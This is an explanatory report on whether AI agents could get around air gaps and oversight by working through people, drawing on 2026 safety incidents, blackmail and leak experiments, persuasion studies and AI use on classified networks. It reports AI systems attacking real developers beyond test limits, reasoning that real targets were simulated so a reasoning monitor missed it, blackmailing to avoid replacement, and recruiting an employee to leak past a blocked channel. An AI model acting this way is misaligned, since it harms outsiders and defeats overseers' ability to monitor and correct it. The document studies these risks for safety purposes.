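Alspach (2026) notes in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions did not involve social engineering. iTnews reports that the model opened accounts with six internet services and got past four CAPTCHAs in the process. In 2023, GPT-4 had needed a TaskRabbit worker to get past a CAPTCHA, so models now depend less on people for such tasks.

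### How far the test conditions explain it

AISI had deliberately made the test permissive. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work as a real attacker would, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

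Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of an AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible.

The conditions explain why the agent was looking for software to attack, but they explain less well why it turned to deceiving people, since the intended solution didn't require deception. The faulty instructions can't be the whole reason either, because AISI saw unapproved actions in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Five models with the same internet access never went beyond the test, although some may have lacked the skill to do so.

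Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, told Scientific American that such behaviour has appeared in models from several developers. He said the developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to get rid of it but have not managed to. The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the models' power. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the report from AISI, a government body, which admits that nobody was watching its test closely enough.

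Because the filters were missing, the incident is limited evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour. But developers and testers often run their most capable models without such filters, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face intrusion, so an autonomous AI might never be subject to them.

Monitoring was the other weakness. AISI's general security systems raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the unapproved activity had begun on the 25th. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American. He said the summer's incidents had weak monitoring in common.

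AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently, and that the two were still working out the scope. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion mentions a separate investigation that METR carried out with Redwood Research. METR has also agreed with Anthropic to investigate four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests.

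### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

AISI cautions that it saw a few events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. iTnews reports that the agent at one point reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

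On 23 October AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 had done it. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. They repeatedly rewrote the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model attacked just as often. It would agree that the attack was harmful, then carry it out.

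Mythos 5 sometimes argued, wrongly, that a real target was simulated, but it never argued that a simulated target was real. An honestly confused model would presumably make both mistakes. AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reasons towards whatever conclusion lets it carry on with its plan.

Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from a chosen point, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The 83 per cent applies only to an agent that has already reached that point. From the start of the task, Mythos 5 took an unapproved action of any kind in about one run in five.

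One of the four incidents that METR is investigating for Anthropic gives a slightly more hopeful result. Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it, and the model uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. When researchers replayed the case with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model's behaviour barely changed, but it stopped when they gave it unambiguous evidence. AISI's plain statement that the target was a real person did not have that effect, perhaps because the model could dismiss it as part of the exercise.

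Whether an AI thinks an employee is fictional makes little difference to the employee, who gets the same messages either way. The AI's belief matters more for predicting what it would do outside a test, where it should have less reason to think that people aren't real. AISI's study covered only cybersecurity evaluations, so it can't show whether the same reasoning would appear in, for example, an AI that handles a company's purchasing.

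Motivated reasoning also makes an AI harder to supervise. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Python incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, did catch the behaviour reliably. OpenAI estimated that reading its models' reasoning would have given more than a day's warning before the Hugging Face breach, but this estimate may not apply to a model whose reasoning rationalises its actions as harmless.

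The Python incident is also relevant to how an autonomous AI might pay people. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. To buy a number, it tried to use login details for online payment companies and looked for cryptocurrency. It could not get even this small amount of money, and used a free email service instead. An agent could try the same methods to get money for a bribe.

### Later models

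AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations and reported in September that it made unapproved supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the researchers gave Astra hard hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of all Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real person or network. Plushcap's summary of the article lists deceptive identities among the violations, so Astra's behavior, like the behavior seen in July, seems to have included deceiving people.

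Clearer instructions helped, but Astra still went out of bounds in a minority of cases when the task stated explicitly what was allowed, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. AISI had not set such limits in July, and this result suggests that they would have reduced the risk but not removed it.

OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because a model can follow rules more often across all its work and still break them more often in the unusual case where it has a hacking task, an open connection and no permitted way forward.

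Anthropic's models seem to be improving on a similar test. In a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going beyond the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models took such action only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the 30 per cent figure could overstate how often they would harm real people.

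### The blackmail experiments

Blackmail would be another way for an AI to get an employee's help, and the best-known evidence on it dates from 2025. Anthropic reported that year that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a test, then published *Agentic Misalignment*, a wider study, in June. The researchers had a model work as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to the company's email. The model could learn from the messages that the company was about to replace it and that the person responsible was having an affair. Nobody asked the model to act on either fact.

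In a study of 16 models, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Willison quotes the study's finding that models from every developer turned to blackmail, leaks or similar acts in at least some cases when that was the only way to save themselves or achieve their goals.

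The obvious criticism is that the researchers arranged the story to lead to blackmail. They gave the model a threat of replacement and a secret about the person behind it, and left it almost no other way to avoid being replaced. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived", the model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. A model might also recognise such a neat plot as a test or as fiction, and act out the expected ending.

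The criticism of the percentages is fair, since the 96 per cent figure does not estimate how often an AI working in a real company would blackmail someone. But the models that resorted to blackmail in the tests had to infer that a private fact gave them power over a person and then use it without being told to, and their training did not stop them.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely on this test. The company now thinks earlier models attempted blackmail mainly because their safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, with no practice at using tools.

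Anthropic trained a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios similar to the tests, but this only reduced the average rate of misconduct across three tests from 22 to 15 per cent. Rewriting the same examples so that the model also explained its values reduced the rate to 3 per cent. Anthropic then got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which the model advised a human user who faced an ethical dilemma. Those examples have little in common with the tests, so it is less likely that the model had only learned to pass them.

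Models may still get a perfect score partly because they recognise a famous test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed the signals inside the model that indicate it has noticed a test. Later models might do better, since Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios close to the test and found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than its successors. Anthropic accepts that its checks cannot yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

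There is also one case outside a test in which an AI agent tried to coerce someone. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permission to act on its user's behalf. Lynch and colleagues recount that when a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from the agent, it published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The stakes were very low, however, and a hostile article about a volunteer's decision gives far less leverage than a secret that could end someone's career.

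### An agent that worked through an employee

Lynch and colleagues also describe a simulation that more closely resembles an air gap, because an employee could cross a barrier that the AI could not. Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, worked as an assistant in a fictional version of Anthropic. It found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result and reported this to its managers, who told it to drop the matter. After the company released the result and the evidence disappeared from a shared folder, Atlas tried to email outside reviewers, but the system blocked the message. Atlas could read a discussion channel shared with other companies but could not post in it.

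Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who could post there. It sent her evidence she would not have found herself, listed the remaining ways to get the information out, and told her outsiders were relying on the false result. When she feared losing her job, it said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career, but it also offered her every document it had. Jenny eventually asked for help wording a message that would look like a routine technical question. Atlas drafted it, and she posted it.

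Another AI model played Jenny, so the result is weak evidence of whether a real employee would have agreed. Jenny was also a promising recruit from the start, because she already had doubts and came to Atlas several times on her own. The researchers had told the model playing her never to suggest leaking, so the idea of using her to reach outsiders came from Atlas.

The researchers could not measure how often models do this, because no single message in the exchange was clearly wrong. The 13 models tested leaked the information directly in nine of 260 runs. The researchers designed the scenario while searching for bad behaviour, so that low rate is not an estimate of how often models would leak information in ordinary workplaces.

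Atlas neither offered Jenny money nor threatened her. It appealed to a cause she already half believed in, much as a recruiter might with the spies in Herbig's study who acted out of divided loyalties. But Jenny only had to type a message at her desk to send the information out of the company. Carrying an unknown device into a guarded control room would have been much harder to pass off as routine, and harder to justify to herself.

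### From these tests to an isolated site

In both the July incident and the Atlas simulation, the AI turned to people after direct attempts had failed. Mythos 5 could not solve its task on the simulated network, and Atlas could not send its email. An air gap would also block direct attempts, so these cases give some reason to expect that an autonomous AI whose task required access to an isolated system might try to use a person, even if nobody suggested it.

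The attempt might not succeed. The July agent met the second of the six conditions, reaching people, without much trouble, but it had already failed the first. It picked two developers who had nothing to do with its task, because of coincidental matches in names and keywords. Such mistakes would be easier to make at an isolated site, where little about the staff and equipment is public, and a message to the wrong employee could alert the one the agent needed to reach.

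The agent also failed to persuade anyone to cooperate, although its request was easy to grant. Open-source maintainers routinely handle code from strangers and can accept it with a click. A nuclear plant employee unexpectedly asked to bring something inside would have more reason to be suspicious and much more to lose. Two maintainers are too few to show how persuasive such an agent is, and controlled experiments on persuasion provide better evidence.

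The blackmail experiments measured whether a model would send a threat. They can't show whether coercion works either, because the victims were fictional and nobody had to decide whether to give in. Coercion was rare among the real spies in Herbig's study. None of the AI agents in these cases asked anyone to carry an object or enter a building.

A directed AI would not need to come up with the idea of using people, because its operators could tell it to. It would then matter whether the model refuses such orders and whether its filters block them. A state might face neither obstacle if it runs its own model or has removed the safeguards from one that anyone can download.

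The tests were also short. The most serious run in July lasted about a day and a half, while about two years passed between van Sabben's recruitment and his delivery to Natanz. No agent in these cases kept up a false identity for nearly that long. But in a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub login details in public, with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A false identity could therefore outlast the agent that created it if another agent took over the account.

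## Experiments on how well AI persuades people to act

Long before software could hold a convincing conversation, people worried about AI were arguing over whether an AI could talk a human guard into releasing it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, turned the argument into a game. One player pretends to be an AI confined to a computer with only a text link to the outside. The other, the gatekeeper, decides whether to let it out. An AI trying to get code into an air-gapped system would need its target to do something different, but it might also have to persuade them through text alone.

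### The AI-box experiments

In the AI box game, the players talk in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. A gatekeeper who holds out wins a small sum agreed in advance. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, one defeated player calls this "not a balanced game", since the gatekeeper can just keep saying no.

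The AI player can lie in character but can't offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats, and a release doesn't count if the gatekeeper was tricked into typing the words without knowing what they were agreeing to. The rules also assume that the gatekeeper has the right to release the AI. Yudkowsky remarks that where security is lax, a real AI might persuade "a night janitor with a cellphone" instead, but says the game doesn't test this. The janitor, who has access but no authority to use it this way, is much closer to the employee an attacker would need at an isolated site.

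Yudkowsky won the first two games, in March and July 2002, with $10 and $20 at stake. He describes three more in his 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* By then people were offering him thousands of dollars to play. He won the first of the three, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked what losing did to him.

Other people have played since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports persuading a gatekeeper called SoundLogic to release the AI, but says that gatekeepers should win by default and knew of only two other AI players who had ever won. When later asked whether they stood by the decision, SoundLogic said that after some thought they did not, and compared it to a passing phase. An employee who had similar second thoughts before their next shift would be useless as a carrier and might report the conversation.

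Players may not reveal what was said unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading a transcript and deciding that the argument would never have worked on them. His worry is reasonable, but the secrecy also keeps outsiders from learning why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have heard an argument that would persuade someone guarding a real AI, or they may have wanted a good story or hoped that a win for the AI player would make people take the danger more seriously. One person who read the log of SoundLogic's game confirmed that the players had followed the rules, but this doesn't show what the argument was. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

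*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* makes the good objection that prison guards rarely let prisoners go, even those cleverer than they are. A guard could lose their job and possibly their freedom, while Yudkowsky's first gatekeeper could lose $10. But letting a prisoner walk out is more conspicuous than carrying a small object past a checkpoint, and the AI players were humans with only a few hours to persuade the gatekeeper. The games show that some people give in to arguments they were sure they could resist, but not how many would, or whether any would with their freedom at risk.

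### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or one of several AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

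The AI models shifted agreement by about 13 points more than the control chat did. The table shows how human persuaders compared on the same scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift they produced | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
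| Champion debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the human persuaders except the ordinary lay people competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. In the coaching sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Coaching narrowed AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points when the researchers compared each group with the AI results from its own study, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be chance. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the studies.) None of the 275 lay people and debaters had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

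AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI sent 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error under two points). Its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Whether the claims were true mattered little, and participants mostly couldn't tell.

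An AI posing as a human handler would have to write at a believable speed, so it would probably lose much of this advantage. But matching champion debaters would still be very useful to an attacker, who couldn't hire such people to write to hundreds of employees day and night. A bigger problem for the attacker is that potential recruits mainly need things that facts can't replace. The Tesla employee, for example, asked for money in advance.

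### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth study measured donations of real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected more than £820,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant chatted for about ten minutes with either a canvasser or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

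Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. With 2,888 participants, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A good part of it came from larger gifts by people who gave something. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. That share is more relevant to air-gapped systems, because an employee either carries a device into a building or doesn't.

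The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who re-rated their opinions, typically about ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. People from the donation study received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably influenced what they gave.

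Someone who agreed after a single conversation could easily change their mind before the next chance to bring something into an isolated site. A handler would keep writing to them in the meantime, but Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

### A week of chat and a request to install an app

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied longer contact, like that which romance scammers use to win a victim's trust before asking for money. The researchers told participants they would spend a week getting to know two people over WhatsApp. One of the two was an AI agent built from Anthropic and OpenAI models. The agent sent short, informal messages with small typing errors, waited before replying, and restarted conversations that went quiet. It had instructions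 to deny being an AI.

On the seventh day, the AI partner and the human partner each asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, about ten (46 per cent) installed it for the AI and about four (18 per cent) for the human.

With so few people, the true rates could be very different from those observed. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 65 per cent for the AI and from 7 to 39 per cent for the human partners. Everyone chatted with both partners, so the strength of the comparison also depends on how many people installed both apps. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 per cent of the time if all four people who installed the app for the human also did so for the AI, and about 18 per cent of the time if none of them did.

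The comparison has other weaknesses. The AI suggested a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, and some people may have found one more useful than the other. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who did this as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues say that real scammers, with months of experience, would probably do better. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, mostly for lack of time or interest. An attacker would have to count them as failures, which makes the rates 31 per cent for the AI and 13 per cent for the humans.

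The study is more useful as a demonstration that an AI can pass as a person for a week and get people to do something it asks, as about ten participants did. Participants rated their trust in the AI higher than their trust in the human (p = 0.007) and sent the AI most of their messages. When the AI forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, a casual apology was enough. One participant suspected it was an AI because its answers were so caring, but asked and believed its denial.

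These results bear on whether written messages could build the kind of trust that Tai Shen Kuo built in person with a Pentagon analyst. A week of text chat produced a feeling of friendship, at least among people who had agreed to chat for 15 minutes a day. The agent's messages were about as long as a person's, so it did not rely on the large number of facts that seems to have given AI its lead over the debaters.

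Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them trafficking victims forced to write to targets. The 34 they asked about AI all reported using ChatGPT every day to translate, polish and draft messages. But all 145 said that the operation hands the conversation to its most experienced people when it is time to get money from the target. Scam operations evidently don't yet trust AI with the most important step, though their reasons may be partly practical, since this step also involves running fake investment websites and laundering the proceeds.

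### From a small favour to a crime

The donors in the charity study risked at most a pound, and anyone who installed the app could delete it a minute later, whereas an employee who smuggles in a device risks prison. Participants also had no reason to feel guilty, since most people approve of giving to Save the Children and trying a friend's favourite app harms nobody. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's persuasiveness may differ when more is at stake.

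Changing someone's opinion is also a poor guide to changing what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. A shift of 13 points also means less if someone starts out firmly opposed. An employee who rated their willingness to help an attacker at 2 out of 100 would still be at only 15 after a shift of that size. In the policy studies, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to AI, but many people have only weak views on such proposals, and most employees presumably feel more strongly about betraying their employer.

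Participants in all these experiments had signed up to talk and were paid for it, whereas an employee at an isolated site has usually been vetted and can block the sender after the first message. In the policy studies, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew a lot about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew little). A technician knows the site's rules on removable media far better than most people know the details of government policy.

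A physical task adds a delay between agreeing and acting. Someone can install an app with a few taps during the chat, but to carry a device into a control room they have to pack it, travel to work, pass the guards and find the right machine, possibly with their phone in a locker at the entrance. They can change their mind at any of these points, and the AI can't answer their doubts. Russia's and Iran's recruitment over Telegram is better evidence that people will commit a physical crime for a stranger who only sends messages, though few of the recruits had to get into a guarded building.

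It is also unclear how well results from one setting apply to another. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model changed what people believed and how they committed small sums of money, but its influence varied between countries and between public policy, finance and health. It was not reliably more successful when it used manipulative tactics more often. If results for health don't carry over to finance, they are a weak basis for predicting whether an AI could persuade people to commit sabotage.

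No experiment is likely to measure directly how well an AI could persuade an unsuspecting employee to commit a serious crime. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers cannot defend causing real harm to people in a study, and such an experiment would certainly be harmful. Expert opinion is of little help. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight experts how much a scheming AI's persuasion would raise the chance that staff in sensitive posts at AI companies make a dangerous decision. The average estimates were around 20 to 30 percentage points, but the answers for one scenario ranged from under 5 to over 30.

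### Mercier's case that people are hard to persuade

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks most fears about persuasion are exaggerated, as he explains in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*. He argues that if listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening. Communication could only develop because people were good at judging whether a claim was plausible and its source trustworthy. This ability, which Mercier calls "open vigilance", lets people readily change their minds when they hear a good argument, but it also makes them cautious. In his view, people today reject true information more often than they accept false information.

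Mercier concludes that propaganda and advertising seldom change many minds, and he told Wiblin that he isn't worried about AI making this worse. The main obstacle is attention, since there is already far more to read than anyone will read. Mercier agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that, on this view, even a very advanced AI would not be much more persuasive than the most persuasive humans. Later results fit that prediction fairly well, since AI beat champion debaters by four or five points on a 100-point scale, and only by writing more.

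Another of his observations helps to explain why people don't always act on their opinions. People who have seen real evidence of a crime by their employer tend to keep quiet out of fear, but those who say that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 accuse it openly, without seeming to fear that it will kill them. Their belief doesn't guide their behaviour as first-hand knowledge would. Someone who moves a slider after a 14-minute chat may have acquired a similarly shallow belief.

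Much of Mercier's case concerns mass persuasion, and he accepts that argument works better one to one. He cites an experiment in which canvassers discussed transgender rights with people at home for 20 minutes and had a small but measurable effect. He says a philosopher like Peter Singer would persuade far more readers if he could answer each of them personally. Mercier doubted that anyone could do this on a large scale, because audiences don't have the time. AI removes the limit on the persuader's time, but the people it tries to persuade still have limited time.

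An attacker targeting one power station needs the attention of only a few employees, not the public, and could pay for it. An AI could offer an engineer a fee for harmless consulting work, much as Kuo paid James Fondren for opinion papers, which would give it a reason to write every week. The vigilance Mercier describes would then partly help the attacker, because a client who has always paid on time has earned some trust.

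### Susceptible and deceived targets

An attack could succeed even if Mercier is right about nearly everyone. Wiblin says most people ignore financial scams, but the one in 20 who doesn't can get into a lot of trouble. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers look for people who are lonely, responsive and not very sceptical, and quickly drop the rest. Average results from experiments are weak evidence of how far the most susceptible people will go.

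However, a scammer can choose among millions of strangers, while just a few dozen people may have the right access to an isolated system, and most of them have passed vetting.

Deception gets around much of this, because the target doesn't have to be disloyal or even unusually trusting. It also partly answers the objection about low stakes. Gressel and colleagues report that romance scams often cost victims tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so messages from a stranger can lead people to ruin themselves financially. But those victims believe they are making a good investment with someone who cares about them, so these cases don't show whether people would knowingly take such risks.

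*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) describes a case from January 2024 in which a finance employee in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million) after joining a video meeting with AI-made fakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Sending money on a manager's instructions was an ordinary part of the job, so the employee was not betraying anyone. Human criminals planned the fraud and, according to Ashraf, used recorded video, so the case is evidence of how convincing AI-made fakes can be but not of an AI persuading someone by itself.

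The equivalent at an isolated site would be a message, apparently from a supplier or manager, telling a technician to load a particular update. The technician would need no persuading if the request looked like routine work. But in Hong Kong the money was sent through the same kind of connected computer that had delivered the lie. The technician would have to take the file through whatever checks the site makes, and colleagues there might ask about it.

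A deceiver may not have to impersonate anyone. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the greater danger is an adviser whose advice is usually good, so that people stop looking for the occasional bad piece, and not the salesman with a pitch that people wrongly imagine. A maintenance engineer who has used an AI assistant for hundreds of jobs might accept its choice of software for the next one without checking it. Experiments on conversations between strangers can't measure that kind of trust, because even the longest gave participants only a week to get to know their partner.

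## AI systems installed inside classified networks

The US defence department has put commercial AI models on its secret networks, where some staff already use an AI assistant. If one of these models misbehaved, no outsider would have had to deceive or bribe anyone to get it in.

### Which models the military uses, and for what

The department grades its cloud computing systems by how sensitive their data is. Impact Level 6 covers secret data, and Impact Level 7 is "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Impact Level 7 may be only semi-official because the cloud security guide from DISA, the department's information systems agency, covered nothing above secret when it was published.

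A system at either level can be part of a large network. ATO Pathways' *For Impact Level 6, the Mission Owner must process connection approval* reproduces a rule requiring the owner of a Level 6 system to get approval to connect it to SIPRNet, the military's network for secret data. A model on that network may be able to reach many other computers without being on the internet. Some classified networks are also not strictly air-gapped, because they exchange files with less secret networks through guarded gateways.

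Anthropic's Claude was the first leading commercial model on these networks. Its uses included intelligence analysis and simulation, according to chief executive Dario Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (AI News, 2026) reports that staff also used it to write memos and help draw up battle plans. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War refused and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of new Pentagon contracts.

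On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight other companies for both levels (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). They include OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that people using Maven, a military system built by the software company Palantir, now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

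The department describes the purpose only in general terms, such as combining data and supporting decisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July that it had given Congress no meaningful detail about how it used or tested the models. In her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026), she also asked why it had chosen Reflection, a company that had not publicly released a model.

The missing detail matters because a model that can only answer questions is much less dangerous than an agent that can run commands and change files. The department's announcement mentions 1.3 million users and hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform, but gives no figures for the classified networks. One official told Vincent in September that even on GenAI.mil, "I can't build agents". The department and the official probably meant different things by "agent".

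### Senator Warner's account of the Mythos test

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command.

Warner was speaking at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on innovation and affordability. He was arguing that developers should have to test advanced models before release, and the story supported his case. The committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses from a trade association and three policy institutes, so none could speak for the NSA.

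An unnamed US official later gave a milder account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that it had found flaws in highly secure systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

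Warner's words spread widely after Shashank Joshi quoted them in The Economist, and some people online took them to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Joshi then wrote that reading the quotation literally would be a mistake, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. He inferred that the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", but he did not describe the test.

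None of these accounts explains what access Mythos started with. The testers may have given it a login inside the networks, or the source code of the programs that run there. It is also unclear how much human experts helped, or whether "broke into" meant taking full control of a system or finding a single weak point.

If the networks were isolated, Mythos must have started inside them or worked on copies of their software. The test would then be worrying evidence of what an AI could do inside an air-gapped network, but not evidence that it could get into one. If Mythos started from the internet, some of the networks were connected when they should not have been, and the attack would resemble Velvet Ant's.

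More than 100 outside security specialists signed a letter opposing a government order that had made Anthropic withdraw its newest models. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. They were not commenting on the classified test, but if they are right, models from the companies that replaced Anthropic might find many of the same flaws.

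### Should an AI count as an insider?

Apollo Research thinks the government should treat installed models as it treats employees who might betray it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) starts from an official US definition of an insider threat as someone who may use authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". The argument therefore requires only that a model has access and might use it to do harm, whether or not the model has real intentions.

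Pistillo and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked information, sabotaged work, used blackmail or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Models have also lied about their actions and secretly tried to use forbidden tools. They conclude that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the one posed by people.

Most of the government's rules on insiders, however, apply only to a "person" or "personnel". An agency could follow them all, vetting and monitoring every employee, without checking the model those employees use. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in conditions like those it will work in, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would limit the damage if it got past both. They also want the government to define which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access. The gap in the rules is real, but Apollo has an interest in the first recommendation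 because it does this kind of testing itself.

Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer made a similar comparison in 2025, in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by misusing legitimate access, and argue that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They also consider the danger that a hostile state could subvert an organisation's AI, which Apollo's memo mostly leaves aside. They admit that most AIs can do little to physical objects and that few real cases are known, and their one recent example is a robot that "kidnapped" 12 other robots.

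Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model may misbehave in an artificial test but not in real use. The British incident of July 2026 weakens this objection to the test evidence a little, since an agent acted against real people, but AISI had switched off the usual filters.

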